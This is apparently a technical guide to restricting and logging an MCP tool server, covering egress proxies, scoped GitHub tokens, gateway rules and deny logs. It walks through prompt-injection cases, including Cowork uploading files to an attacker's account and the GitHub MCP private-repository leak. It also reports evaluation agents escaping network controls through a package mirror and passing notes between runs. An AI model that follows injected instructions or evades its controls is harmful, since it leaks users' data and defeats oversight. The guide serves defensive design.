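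Claude Code's documented rule is looser. After a hostname passes the allowlist, the proxy looks it up and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, which include the machine's own addresses and the link-local range that contains the metadata service. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

The word "only" matters because, if a name has both a public and a local address, safety depends on which one the proxy uses. The rule also lets an allowed name resolve to an address in a private range such as `10.0.0.0/8`, which Syed and Model Context Protocol would block. Allowing private addresses makes sense for developers who need their company's intranet, but docs-helper doesn't need it, so its operator can refuse every internal address.

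The check doesn't cover connections to a numeric address, which Claude Code handles according to the allowlist and the permission mode. It also doesn't cover connections that go through a company's own proxy, because that proxy does the lookup. An administrator who routes traffic this way has to make sure the proxy checks addresses too.

### Files that left through a permitted domain

Checking that traffic goes to the right address isn't enough if the service there has other customers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 14 January 2026) drew attention to an attack on Anthropic's desktop agent, found by the security company PromptArmor.

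Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to domains on an allowlist, including `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. In the attack, a file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential that identifies a customer's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through Anthropic's Files API with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. The files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

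The virtual machine did what its designers intended. Claude read only files that the user had shared, and it contacted only a permitted domain. But nothing checked whose account would receive the upload.

A rule about paths wouldn't have helped, because every customer uploads files to the same path and the API key determines which account receives them. So Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts requests to its API and passes only those whose key is the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf, since that fetch would start outside the virtual machine and bypass its network controls.

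Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine rather than on its own servers, which couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But Anthropic points out that mechanisms outside the virtual machine's kernel would keep working even if an agent gained root access inside it, so this proxy is presumably more exposed than one on the host would be.

This incident led Anthropic to treat allowing a domain as granting access to every function reachable there. The proxy that failed was Anthropic's own, which is a reason to use established software where possible. However, a well-tested proxy with the same hostname rule would also have allowed the upload.

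Permitting all of `api.github.com` would expose docs-helper in the same way, since a request there can carry anyone's token. The policy's `requests` line removes most of this risk because GitHub's request paths include the repository, so docs-helper could create only issues in `acme/docs`, whichever token it used. The operator can also have the proxy supply the token so that docs-helper never holds it.

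Docs-helper could still send out a confidential page by copying it into an issue. A network rule can't prevent this without also blocking legitimate issues, so if `acme/docs` is public, the operator should keep confidential pages out of `/srv/docs`.

### Package registries and web search

A common objection to strict allowlists is that agents can't predict which hosts they will need. A coding agent may have to install packages from several registries and look up an unfamiliar error message. If every new host needs an administrator's approval, people will look for ways to turn the limit off.

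Strict limits do have drawbacks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without a strict policy that combined a fixed network allowlist with limits on files and administrator rights. Under the policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. At least 82 of the tasks could still be solved under the policy, so most of the drop in success wasn't caused by the rules making tasks impossible.

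The network limit may be responsible for only a small part of the lost success. For two of the models, the researchers also published results with administrator rights removed but files and the network left open:

| Model | No limits | No administrator rights | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, success | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5, success | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cost of all tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
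| Grok 4.5, cost of all tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

Most of the drop in success came before the network limit applied. Grok's costs rose by about half when the remaining limits were added, but the study can't separate the effect of the network limit from that of the file system limit. The agents didn't know about the restrictions in advance. An agent with a list of permitted hosts might waste less effort, though the study didn't test this.

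Claude Code can ask the user the first time a command needs a new host, and the user can allow that host for the session or permanently. This is flexible, but users approve nearly every prompt, and permanent approvals accumulate. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts unless a strict setting is on. Docker also requests approval for unlisted hosts under its "Balanced" and "Locked Down" presets.

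Docker offers organizations a safer version, in which an administrator defines which destinations developers may approve and the developer confirms each one before a sandbox can use it. Docker checks first for a denial, then for the organization's permission, and then for the developer's approval. A careless developer can therefore open only destinations that the administrator has accepted.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. Approval applies only to that command and ends when it finishes. This prevents permissions from accumulating, but both the request and the review come from models, which can make mistakes. An operator who wants a fixed upper limit can turn on `strictAllowlist`, which makes Claude Code refuse both hosts not on the allowlist and per-command additions.

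**Mirrors.** A company can run its own copy of a package registry and allow agents to reach only that. This replaces many destinations with one, but the mirror needs internet access and becomes part of the boundary. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents got past the network controls through vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the package mirror they were allowed to use, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier, agents had used the mirror's shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs. As Houlamy and colleagues point out, a rule about destinations couldn't have stopped either, because both went through a permitted service.

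A mirror therefore needs limits of its own. It should give agents read-only access, with no shared credentials that allow writing, and it should be able to contact only the registries it copies. The operator also has to decide which packages the mirror serves. *Avalon-M1* reports that in some training tasks, Go's public module service would supply later versions of the code that agents were supposed to write. A company might also want to block package versions that nobody has reviewed.

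**Strict allowlists** work best when a job can be divided into stages. The *Avalon-M1* proxy can apply one policy while a sandbox installs its packages and a narrower one before the agent runs its first command. The call that changes the policy returns only once the new policy is in force, so the agent can't start under the old one. A rule from NVIDIA narrows access by program, letting only the installers `pip` and `uv` contact the Python package registry.

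Administrators should check ready-made allowlists. Docker's "Balanced" preset, for example, includes package managers, code hosts and cloud services. Many such services accept uploads from anyone with an account, so after the Cowork case, administrators should treat each entry as a possible route for data to leave.

Web search may bypass the proxy. Claude Code's search and page-fetching tools run outside its sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Neither the allowed domains nor the strict setting limits page fetching. If an operator restricts only shell commands, data can still leave in a search query or URL.

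The strict allowlist clearly suits docs-helper, whose operator installs the packages before it starts, which has no search tool, and whose work always uses the same host. The allowlist blocks nothing that docs-helper needs in normal use, so a request for any other host means that docs-helper has changed, has a bug or is under attack. A general coding agent needs more flexibility, but its user can still run tool servers like docs-helper under their own strict policies.

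## Enforcing limits on external systems

A network rule controls which services a server can reach, but one connection can carry both permitted and forbidden actions. A database client, for example, can read a table or empty it over the same connection. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) gives the example of Google's MCP server for Gmail, which receives every tool call at a single web address, so a proxy that checks only hosts and paths can't distinguish a search from a deletion. Once a tool server holds a credential for a service like these, its operator also has to limit what the server can do with that credential.

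### Private data in a public repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the danger with GitHub's official MCP server. In the demonstration, a user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could open an issue. One issue contained instructions aimed at agents. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions, read the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The pull request revealed the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

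The server's code had no bug. The user's token authorized every call, and every call went to GitHub, so a rule limiting which hosts the server could reach would have allowed them all. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server alone. The NSA attributes the leak to the user giving the tools blanket access to all private and public repositories instead of particular ones.

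An operator can narrow this access in the credential itself or in a gateway that checks each tool call.

### Narrowing the credential

Many services define a token's permissions through OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of access that a user grants to an application. These scopes can be very broad. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, including their code, collaborators and webhooks. The `public_repo` scope leaves out private repositories but still allows changes to code, and no scope covers only issues.

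iximiuz Labs' *Control MCP Tool Access with Fine-Grained Policies*, a lesson on a gateway called Pomerium, shows the consequence. A student adds a `create_repo` tool to a server that previously only read from GitHub. The tool works without any new consent, because the token already has the `repo` scope. The same scope covers opening an issue, so it can't permit one action without the other.

GitHub also offers narrower tokens. In 2022, GitHub introduced personal tokens with more than 50 separate permissions, each of which the user can set to no access, read, or read and write. A GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, uses similar permissions. If acme installed such an app, the app could request a token for docs-helper with these settings:

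```json
{"repositories": ["docs"], "permissions": {"issues": "write"}}
```

The token can't create repositories, because GitHub puts that under a separate `administration` permission. It expires after one hour, according to AprovanLabs' published copy of GitHub's interface description. The request needs the `repositories` field, because without it the token covers every repository the app can reach.

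Even this token allows more than docs-helper's policy does. GitHub's `issues` permission also covers comments, labels and milestones, and a token that can write issues can also close them, even though the operator ruled out `close_issue` during the inventory. GitHub also lists merging pull requests under the same permission as commenting on them.

A stolen token can do less damage if it expires quickly. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, recommends credentials that expire when the task ends, because a long-lived key may remain in memory or logs afterward. But a short lifetime does little to stop misuse during the task, since an agent can read a table and send it elsewhere within seconds. Silverlock also recommends binding each token to a second key that the model never receives, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. In DPoP,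 an existing standard for this, the proof covers a request's method and address but not its body, so something else still has to check the arguments in the body.

A token limited to one repository would have prevented the GitHub leak, but Invariant Labs says token permissions are often too rigid for an agent's work. It recommends rules that adapt while the agent runs, and its own product enforces such rules. A fixed token still suits docs-helper because it always needs the same repository.

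### Keeping the token out of the server

Docs-helper doesn't need to hold the token for GitHub to accept its requests. For deployments that need extra protection, Anthropic suggests a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the token to each request.

For docs-helper, the launcher would set `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a placeholder, and the egress proxy would swap in the real token after checking the request against the policy. The proxy described in Docker's *Credentials* makes this swap only for named hosts, as Claude Code's does. For SSH keys, Docker instead lets programs in its sandbox ask an SSH agent on the host to sign data, without letting them read the private key.

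Grepular's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* points out that a program gains nothing by going around the proxy, because its request then has no credential. Grepular's proxy can also add a token to read requests only. Docs-helper's proxy would add the token only to the request that creates an issue in `acme/docs`.

If an injected prompt made docs-helper send an attacker's token, as happened with the API key in the Cowork case, a proxy that replaces only the placeholder would forward that token unchanged. The proxy should therefore set the authorization header itself on every request, whatever docs-helper sent.

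The token should have a narrow scope even if masking hides it from docs-helper. A compromised docs-helper could still send any request that the policy permits, and the proxy would attach the real credential.

### One call through a gateway

GitHub's permissions can't express "open issues but don't close them" or "at most twenty a day". A gateway can enforce both limits because it reads each tool call before the server receives it.

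The gateway has to be the only way to reach the tools. Otherwise, an agent with a shell, a GitHub token and an open network could skip the gateway and call GitHub directly. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at AWS, compares the gateway to the single hole in a box around the agent. Brooker explains that the agent can't bypass AWS's gateway because the environment it runs in blocks all its other network traffic.

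Suppose the agent calls `open_issue` for `acme/docs`. The gateway handles the call in this order:

1. Identify the caller from its login, not from anything the model wrote.
2. Find a rule that permits this caller to use this tool.
3. Compare the arguments with the rule, and refuse the call if a required one is missing.
4. Check the quota and count the call. The gateway should do both in one operation, or two simultaneous calls could each pass as the day's twentieth.
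5. Forward the call, refuse it, or ask a person.

The gateway must forward exactly the request it checked. Silverlock recommends making the complete request, including its arguments and recipient, unchangeable before the check. Otherwise, a later change could turn an approved call into a forbidden one. A similar race can occur between checking a file path and opening the file.

The earlier Cedar rule for Docker's gateway covered the tool and its repository argument. AWS's gateway can also base its decision on the user's identity. Following the pattern of Brooker's example, a rule for docs-helper could look like this:

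```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"docs-helper__open_issue",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<identifier of the gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "docs-agent" &&
  context.input has repository &&
  context.input.repository == "acme/docs"
};
```

Unless another permit matches, the gateway refuses calls from another user, for another repository or without a repository. In Docker's version of Cedar, a condition on the caller never matches, so administrators must assign the whole policy to a team instead.

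The rule leaves out the quota, which needs a separate count. In a similar example from Brooker, a shop allows one refund per order, up to the original price, but the article's sample rule only checks that the refund is under 500. To enforce the full policy, the gateway would have to look up the order's price and any earlier refunds.

Docker's *MCP access policies* explains how a rule can require confirmation. An administrator adds `@requireApproval` to a permit, and the gateway then prompts the client that made the call. If the client can't display the prompt, the gateway refuses the call. The prompt identifies the server or gateway tool and gives the administrator's reason but omits the arguments, so a user approving `open_issue` wouldn't see the repository or the text of the issue. Docker also warns that an autonomous client can answer the prompt itself, and recommends a `forbid` for anything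 that must never happen.

To avoid the routine approvals seen with Claude Code, Silverlock would reserve prompts for new or changed permissions and for a few high-risk actions.

The next table compares the limits when an agent tries to misuse docs-helper's access to GitHub.

| Attempt | Token with `repo` scope | Token for issues in `acme/docs` | Gateway with rule and quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an issue in `acme/website` | succeeds | fails | fails |
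| Create a repository | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Close an issue in `acme/docs` | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Open a 21st issue in one day | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Copy a confidential page into a permitted issue | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The last column applies only to tool calls. If a compromised docs-helper contacts GitHub on its own, the request bypasses the gateway, and only the token's permissions and the egress proxy limit what it can do.

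### Hiding a tool doesn't block it

When given an older token, GitHub's MCP server reads the token's scopes at start-up and shows the agent only the tools those scopes cover (GitHub, 2026). For the newer fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses calls that the token doesn't permit.

The filter makes the list shorter and prevents some failed calls, but it isn't a security limit. According to the document reproduced in Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a server that can't read the scopes logs a warning and hides nothing. This is sensible for a convenience feature because the API still enforces the token's permissions, but it would be dangerous if the filter were the only barrier.

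In MCP, listing tools and calling a tool are separate requests. Hiding a tool only removes it from the list, so a client that has its name can still call it unless the server or a gateway also checks the call. An agent could get the name from documentation, an older list or an injected prompt.

Docker's gateway and Pomerium both check calls but don't filter the list of tools, so an agent may see tools it isn't allowed to use. In the iximiuz Labs lesson, the student adds a rule that denies `create_repo`. The gateway then rejects the next call with an error before it reaches the server, although the token would have allowed it.

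That rule matches one exact name. If a developer renamed the tool or added `delete_repo`, the gateway would allow calls to the new name. Pomerium advises using tool names only in deny rules, because in an allow rule they can block other messages, such as the request for the list of tools. An operator can still deny by default by using Pomerium's `not_in` condition to block calls to any tool except `read_file`, `write_report` or `open_issue`.

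### Checking which server is behind a name

A tool rule is only as reliable as the link between the server's name and the program that runs. Docker lets developers choose the name when they register a server, so someone could register a different program as `docs-helper` and receive its permissions. The company can prevent this with a registration rule that checks the server's identity as well. For a program on the user's machine, Docker uses the path of the executable:

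```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"register", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"docs-helper" &&
  resource.identityURL == "/opt/docs-helper/start"
};
```

The rule applies only to new registrations. If a developer had already registered another program under that name, Docker would keep the old entry, and the administrator would have to block its calls separately.

A server's path or web address doesn't show who has approved it, so Metere's proposal, published in May 2026, adds a signed statement that does. The server publishes a short JSON document with its identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the highest sensitivity level it may handle. The document also specifies that it is for an MCP server, identifies the signing key, and can list the hosts where it is valid. The signature covers all these fields, so changing any of them invalidates the signature.

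When an agent's host application connects, it reads the document and checks that:

- the document is well formed and declares an MCP server
- it has a signature from a key on the host's own list of trusted keys
- the key hasn't expired and has authority to approve this clearance
- the signature matches the document
- the clearance is high enough for the work
- the server's address is on the document's list of hosts, if it has one

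The first failure ends the process. For the clearance check, each level has a number, such as 0 for public, 1 for internal and 2 for confidential, and the host requires

rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(required clearance)

The limit on each key's authority stops a publisher from promoting its own server. If the host trusts a key only up to "internal", a document signed with that key can't make a server "confidential".

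Before each tool call, the host repeats the clearance check and checks that the tool is on the operator's closed list for that server. If docs-helper began offering `delete_file` after an update, the host would refuse calls to it because it isn't on the list. The proposal has a strict enforcement mode, which refuses a server that fails the checks, and an open mode, which issues a warning and lets the host continue.

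The signature covers neither the list of tools nor the server's code, so an operator could change what `open_issue` does without invalidating the document. Metere leaves this to a separate monitor that compares each tool's definition with the one the host first received. The monitor would miss a change to the code if the definition stayed the same. The document also has no expiry date of its own, and Metere lists online revocation of compromised signing keys as future work.

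The Gmail server that prompted the design doesn't publish a signed document. The host admits it using a locally signed configuration, and the closed list blocks a tool for deleting mail. An operator can get that protection today from an ordinary gateway. The list checks tool names but not arguments, so docs-helper would still need the Cedar rule to keep its issues in `acme/docs`.

### Harm from permitted actions

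Metere states that attested admission doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools. Gateways have the same limit, because an agent allowed to read private repositories and write to public ones can leak data without making a forbidden call. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

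Filters are the least disruptive remedy. Since August 2025, GitHub has scanned tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would have missed the salary in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential. In December 2025, GitHub added a "Lockdown mode" that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. This addresses the source of the injected instructions, but an agent in this mode may miss useful bug reports from strangers, a main reason to have a public issue tracker.

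Invariant Labs proposes a rule about sequences of calls. Once an agent has used one repository, the gateway refuses calls to any other for the rest of the session. For any two repository calls a and b in a session, the rule requires

owner(a) = owner(b) and repo(a) = repo(b)

In the demonstration, the agent could then have read the public issues but not the private repositories. The rule is easy to enforce, because the gateway only has to track one repository. But it prevents ordinary work that spans two repositories, such as updating a library and the program that uses it. It also doesn't cover other services, so an agent could read a private repository and send the contents by email.

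Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" instead ties an agent's permissions to the sensitivity of the data it reads. When an agent reads protected data, the system removes some of its permissions for the rest of the task. In its example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary. The agent may contact the processor's support desk at first, but the system removes that permission before it lets the model read the report. If a note in a ledger later contains an instruction to attach the account history to a support case, the agent's request fails.

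The main drawback is that the system also blocks harmless actions. If docs-helper lost `open_issue` after reading a confidential page, it couldn't report a broken link on that page. A new task that received the same protected information would begin with the same restrictions. The ratchet also adds delay, since every enforcement point has to confirm the change before the model gets the data, and a timeout blocks the response. Someone must also classify the data in advance.

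A more precise approach would label each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it, then check the labels before anything leaves. The difficulty is that a model can mix everything it has read into one paragraph. Silverlock writes that enforcement can't rely on the model to preserve the labels, and doesn't know of a widely deployed system that tracks them from start to finish. Without reliable tracking inside the model, the safe assumption is that its output is as sensitive as the most sensitive item it has read:

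label(output) = max(label(item₁), …, label(itemₙ))

One confidential page would then make every later issue in the session confidential, and the labels would be no more precise than the ratchet. Trusting the model to keep secrets apart is risky. Silverlock cites *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

The remaining option is to restrict the form of the output. Silverlock's finance agent can post only a status and numerical totals, with no free text, so an injected prompt can add little. Docs-helper could be restricted in a similar way by having trusted code outside the model write each issue from a template. The model would supply a page name and a line number, and the code would check that the page is public, test the link on that line and fill in the rest. The agent could then no longer copy a confidential page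 into an issue, but it also couldn't explain why a link broke or suggest a replacement, which may be the most useful part of the report.

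## Recording refused actions

A deny log records the operations that an enforcement point refused. Someone reading it months later should be able to tell who made each request, when, through which server and tool, and for what resource. It should also show which rule and policy version led to the refusal, and whether anything changed despite the refusal.

Suppose an agent asks the hypothetical docs-helper to save a report over the install guide. The policy lets docs-helper write only to `/srv/docs/out`, so its path check refuses. The entry could look like this:

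```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:31:07.482Z",
  "sequence": 1184,
  "request_id": "7f3c9a52-41de-4b0e-9c7a-2f60d1b8e395",
  "session_id": "s-0417",
  "user": "user-0412",
  "agent": "docs-agent",
  "server": {"name": "docs-helper", "version": "2.3.1"},
  "tool": "write_report",
  "operation": "write",
  "resource": {"requested": "/srv/docs/out/../install.md",
               "resolved": "/srv/docs/install.md"},
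  "content": {"bytes": 2140, "keyed_hash": "<hash of the text>"},
  "decision": "deny",
  "mode": "enforce",
  "enforcement_point": "path-check",
  "rule": "default-deny",
  "policy_sha256": "<hash of the policy file>",
  "effect": "none",
  "previous_hash": "<hash of entry 1183>"
}
```

`time` is in UTC, so entries from different machines sort correctly. `sequence` rises by one with each entry, so a gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry. `request_id` identifies this call, and `session_id` groups the calls from one conversation. `user` and `agent` come from the login, not from the model. `server` and `tool` identify the server and tool the request went through.

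`operation` and `resource` describe the action the agent requested. The requested path is the text the model wrote, and the resolved path is the file it leads to. A reader needs both, because the `..` in the requested path may help explain what went wrong. `content` is a placeholder for the report's text.

`decision` is the policy's decision, `mode` records whether it was enforced, and `enforcement_point` names the component that made it. The `rule` is default deny because no permit matched and no rule specifically prohibited overwriting that file. The policy file has no version number, so `policy_sha256` stores its hash, which the team can use to find the exact version in its code repository.

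`effect` is "none" because the check ran before docs-helper opened the file. It would be "partial" if a tool had changed one file before being refused access to a second, and "unknown" if the process had crashed midway. `previous_hash` protects the log against alteration.

### Refusals that leave no record

Several components can refuse docs-helper's requests, and most of them record nothing unless someone sets them up to do so.

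| Where the refusal happens | Example | Record by default |
|---|---|---|
| Docs-helper's own code | write to `/srv/docs/install.md` | none, unless the developer added logging |
| Bubblewrap's mounts | open `/srv/docs-private` | none |
| Landlock | delete a report | none if a launcher applied the rules |
| Seccomp | a blocked system call that returns an error | none |
| Egress proxy | connect to `files.example.net` | depends on the proxy |
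| Gateway | open an issue in `acme/website` | depends on the gateway |

Bubblewrap hides a directory by leaving it out of the sandbox's filesystem, so the kernel reports an ordinary missing file. According to vznjs' *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts*, which documents a wrapper around Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the wrapper can read a list of violations on macOS, but on Linux the forbidden read just fails.

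According to Linux man-pages' *landlock_restrict_self(2)*, the kernel by default logs Landlock refusals when a program has restricted itself, because they usually point to a bug or an attack. It doesn't log them when one program sets the rules and then starts another, as docs-helper's launcher does. To have docs-helper's refusals logged, the launcher has to set the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON`. The manual recommends this flag only where every program that might run should comply with the rules. Docs-helper meets that condition because it may not start other programs.

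The kernel logs refusals only if its audit system is on, and it may silently drop records when the audit queue is full. Salaün describes a partial check. When a Landlock domain (one set of restrictions in force) ends, the kernel writes a record with the domain's total number of refusals, including those it didn't log. If the total is nine and the log holds four, five are missing.

Seccomp filters also need a flag to log some refusals. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the kernel logs a filter's decision to kill a process by default, but logs a decision to return an error only if the filter requests logging or the kernel is already auditing the process.

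Gateways have similar gaps. AWS's gateway writes no logs until an administrator sets up a destination for them (AWS, *AgentCore provided gateway metrics and logs*), and traces need a separate one-time setup (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*). A trace records the steps of one request, and each step is called a span. In agentgateway, another gateway, a filter that drops a request's main span also drops every policy decision recorded under it. An administrator who filters out routine requests to save storage could also lose the records of refusals.

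### What a virtual machine hides

Companies use endpoint detection and response software to monitor the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that isolated Claude Cowork also prevented this software from monitoring the programs inside, because the whole virtual machine appeared as a single process.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, which help a security team investigate an attack but not interrupt one in progress. It advises anyone building a similar product to discuss this with customers early.

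The same trade-off applies to docs-helper. The company's software can still monitor it in a bubblewrap sandbox, but in a virtual machine the operator depends on records that leave the machine. Records that stay inside are less reliable because an attacker who gained root access there could edit them. A gateway and an egress proxy on the host avoid both problems for traffic that passes through them, but neither can record which files docs-helper opens.

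### Joining the records

One call can create entries in several logs, and an investigator has to know which entries belong together. The MCP message number isn't enough to match them, because different calls can have the same number. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) sent two calls through AWS's gateway, and both had message number 1. AWS gave each call its own request ID and trace ID, which distinguished them.

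For docs-helper, the gateway can create the ID when a call arrives and send it in the message's metadata. Docs-helper includes it in its path-check entries and adds it as a header to its requests to GitHub. The proxy records the header and removes it before forwarding the request.

The kernel doesn't receive this ID. Its records contain a process number and a time, so an investigator has to match them with the calls docs-helper was handling at that moment. If it was handling several, the investigator has to guess which one was responsible. A compromised docs-helper could also attach the wrong ID to a connection. The proxy's record would then show the correct destination and sandbox but the wrong call.

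### The NSA's guidance and two existing designs

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA recommends that operators log every tool and model invocation, not only refused ones, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. The log should include source information from HTTP headers where available, let a reader trace a sequence of actions across sessions, and help detect repeated or malformed requests and authorization failures. The NSA also recommends feeding the logs into the organization's existing security monitoring.

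Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, requires an audit entry for every decision, whether or not the gateway allows the call. AWS's policy service records its decisions in traces. The AWS column below describes a record that Kanno published in December 2025, when the service was in preview.

| Question | Microsoft's audit entry | AWS's trace record |
|---|---|---|
| When? | yes | yes |
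| Who asked? | the agent | no |
| Which server? | no | the gateway |
| Which tool and arguments? | yes | in a separate gateway log |
| Which rule? | only in a free-text reason | list of deciding policies |
| Which policy version? | no | no |
| Which request? | no | request and trace IDs |

Microsoft's entry would be hard to use if two servers both offered a `write_report` tool. Neither record includes the policy's version, so if someone later changed a rule, an investigator would have to reconstruct the old policy from other records. In Kanno's example, the list of deciding policies was empty because the request matched no permit and the service refused it by default. A rule field therefore needs a value such as `default-deny` so that readers can distinguish a default refusal from a missing value.

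### Secrets, tampering and storage

The NSA's request for exact parameters conflicts with keeping secrets out of logs. A refused call may contain a password or a confidential page, and the log would then hold a copy that more people can read. AWS advises customers to redact sensitive data before it reaches the log, and offers automatic masking. Masking, like GitHub's scan for secrets, works best on data with a recognisable form.

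Docs-helper's entry keeps the full path but replaces the report's text with its length and a keyed hash. An investigator who suspects the text was a particular page can hash that page with the same key and compare the hashes. An unkeyed hash would be riskier for short values, since anyone could hash a list of likely passwords and look for a match. If the company needs to keep the exact text, as the NSA recommends, it can put an encrypted copy in a separate store that fewer people can read.

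File paths can be sensitive too. Salaün warns that the kernel's audit records cover every sandboxed process on the machine, including the files each one tried to open, and that only trusted users should have access to these records.

The log needs protection from the server it describes. Docs-helper should pass its entries to a collector, a program that runs under another account and writes them to a store that docs-helper can't open. A compromised docs-helper could still stop reporting its own refusals, which is a reason to rely more on records from the gateway and proxy.

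The `previous_hash` field links the entries into a chain. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, H a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, the collector computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

and puts each result in the next entry. Changing entry 1000 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value in entry 1001. But someone who controls the whole store could recompute every later hash, or cut off the newest entries. The operator can catch this by regularly copying the latest hash to a system with different administrators.

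Microsoft's specification calls its audit trail immutable, but it only requires the gateway to give callers a copy of the log that they can't change, which doesn't protect the original. Operators can choose whether to forward entries to an outside store. A related component keeps only its last 1,000 calls. At the specification's default rate limit of 100 calls in five minutes, one busy agent could push an entry out in 50 minutes.

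AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 7 days, records of model invocations for 30 to 90 days, and audit logs for as long as regulations require, often seven years. A deny log belongs with the audit logs, because a company may discover an attack months after it happened.

Logs can also expose other agents to an attack. After the exercise in which a phishing prompt made Claude send out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on their internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Refused requests can contain similar prompts, so an agent that summarises the deny log for a security team needs tight limits of its own.

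### What a deny log can prove

One entry shows only that an enforcement point refused one request. The agent may have kept trying, or reached the same file by another route.

A recorded denial doesn't always mean the request was blocked. AWS lets administrators run a policy engine in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which evaluates requests without blocking any. Kanno tested this mode with a refund limit of $1,000 and requested refunds of $500 and $2,000. Both went through, and both looked like ordinary successes in the gateway's log. Only the trace recorded the decision on the larger refund as "DENY", with the mode in a separate field. A reader who searched for "DENY" and ignored the mode would have counted a completed refund as a blocked one.

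An empty log could mean that docs-helper attempted nothing its policy forbids, that its traffic is bypassing the enforcement point, or that the enforcement is broken. The bug that GitLab describes in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, where an empty allowlist left the network open, would have produced no refusals.

In terms of probability, an empty log changes the odds that enforcement works by the factor

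P(empty | working) / P(empty | broken)

If docs-helper rarely requests anything forbidden, both probabilities and the factor are close to 1, and the operator learns almost nothing from an empty log. Scheduling a request that the policy must refuse makes the top probability nearly zero, so an empty log becomes strong evidence of a fault. Counting allowed requests also helps, because a log with neither refused nor allowed requests on a working day suggests that the traffic has gone elsewhere.

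Microsoft's specification has the same ambiguity elsewhere. When its gateway can't reach the database of known vulnerabilities, it returns an empty list and logs an error. The specification calls this failing closed, but a program that reads only the list would act as if there were no vulnerabilities.

A log of refused actions also leaves out harm done through permitted ones. Anthropic writes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the logs show only a successful, authorized call, and there is no later signal to detect. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

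A log that includes successful changes gives some signal, but only after a leak has happened. Docs-helper's policy requires such a log, so if a confidential page turned up in an issue, the team could find the call that posted it and look for others from the same session.

### From refusals to policy changes

Salaün writes that a large number of Landlock refusals means either an attack or a bug in the policy. A few features help an operator tell which it is.

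Refusals caused by a policy bug usually start right after somebody changes the policy or updates the server, and they involve the same resource each time the same tool runs. For example, if docs-helper 2.4 keeps its certificates in a new directory, every attempt to open an issue will fail in the same way. Refusals caused by an attack are more likely to involve resources unrelated to documentation, such as SSH keys, or a series of different paths or hosts in one session. They also often follow the reading of a particular page.

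A third possibility is that the agent met an error and tried other routes to finish its task. This can look like an attack. The refusal was right in either case, but the operator has to read the whole session to tell the two apart.

Alerts should depend on what is normal for the server. AWS warns that alarms without a baseline create noise that people learn to ignore. Docs-helper normally has almost no refusals, so a single attempt to reach an unlisted host deserves an alert. Reaching the daily limit on issues can wait for a weekly review. The collector should also raise an alert if entries stop arriving. It should combine identical refusals into one entry with a count, so that nobody can bury an important refusal under thousands of copies of another.

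Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's sandbox to start with minimal permissions and expand them after reviewing violations to see what access is needed. This works well while an operator is setting up a server with harmless data, but in normal use it lets whoever causes the refusals influence the policy. If an attacker's hidden instructions made docs-helper try to contact `files.example.net` every day, a tired administrator might eventually allow it. Before widening a rule, someone should find the code or task that needs the access, and a second person should approve the change.

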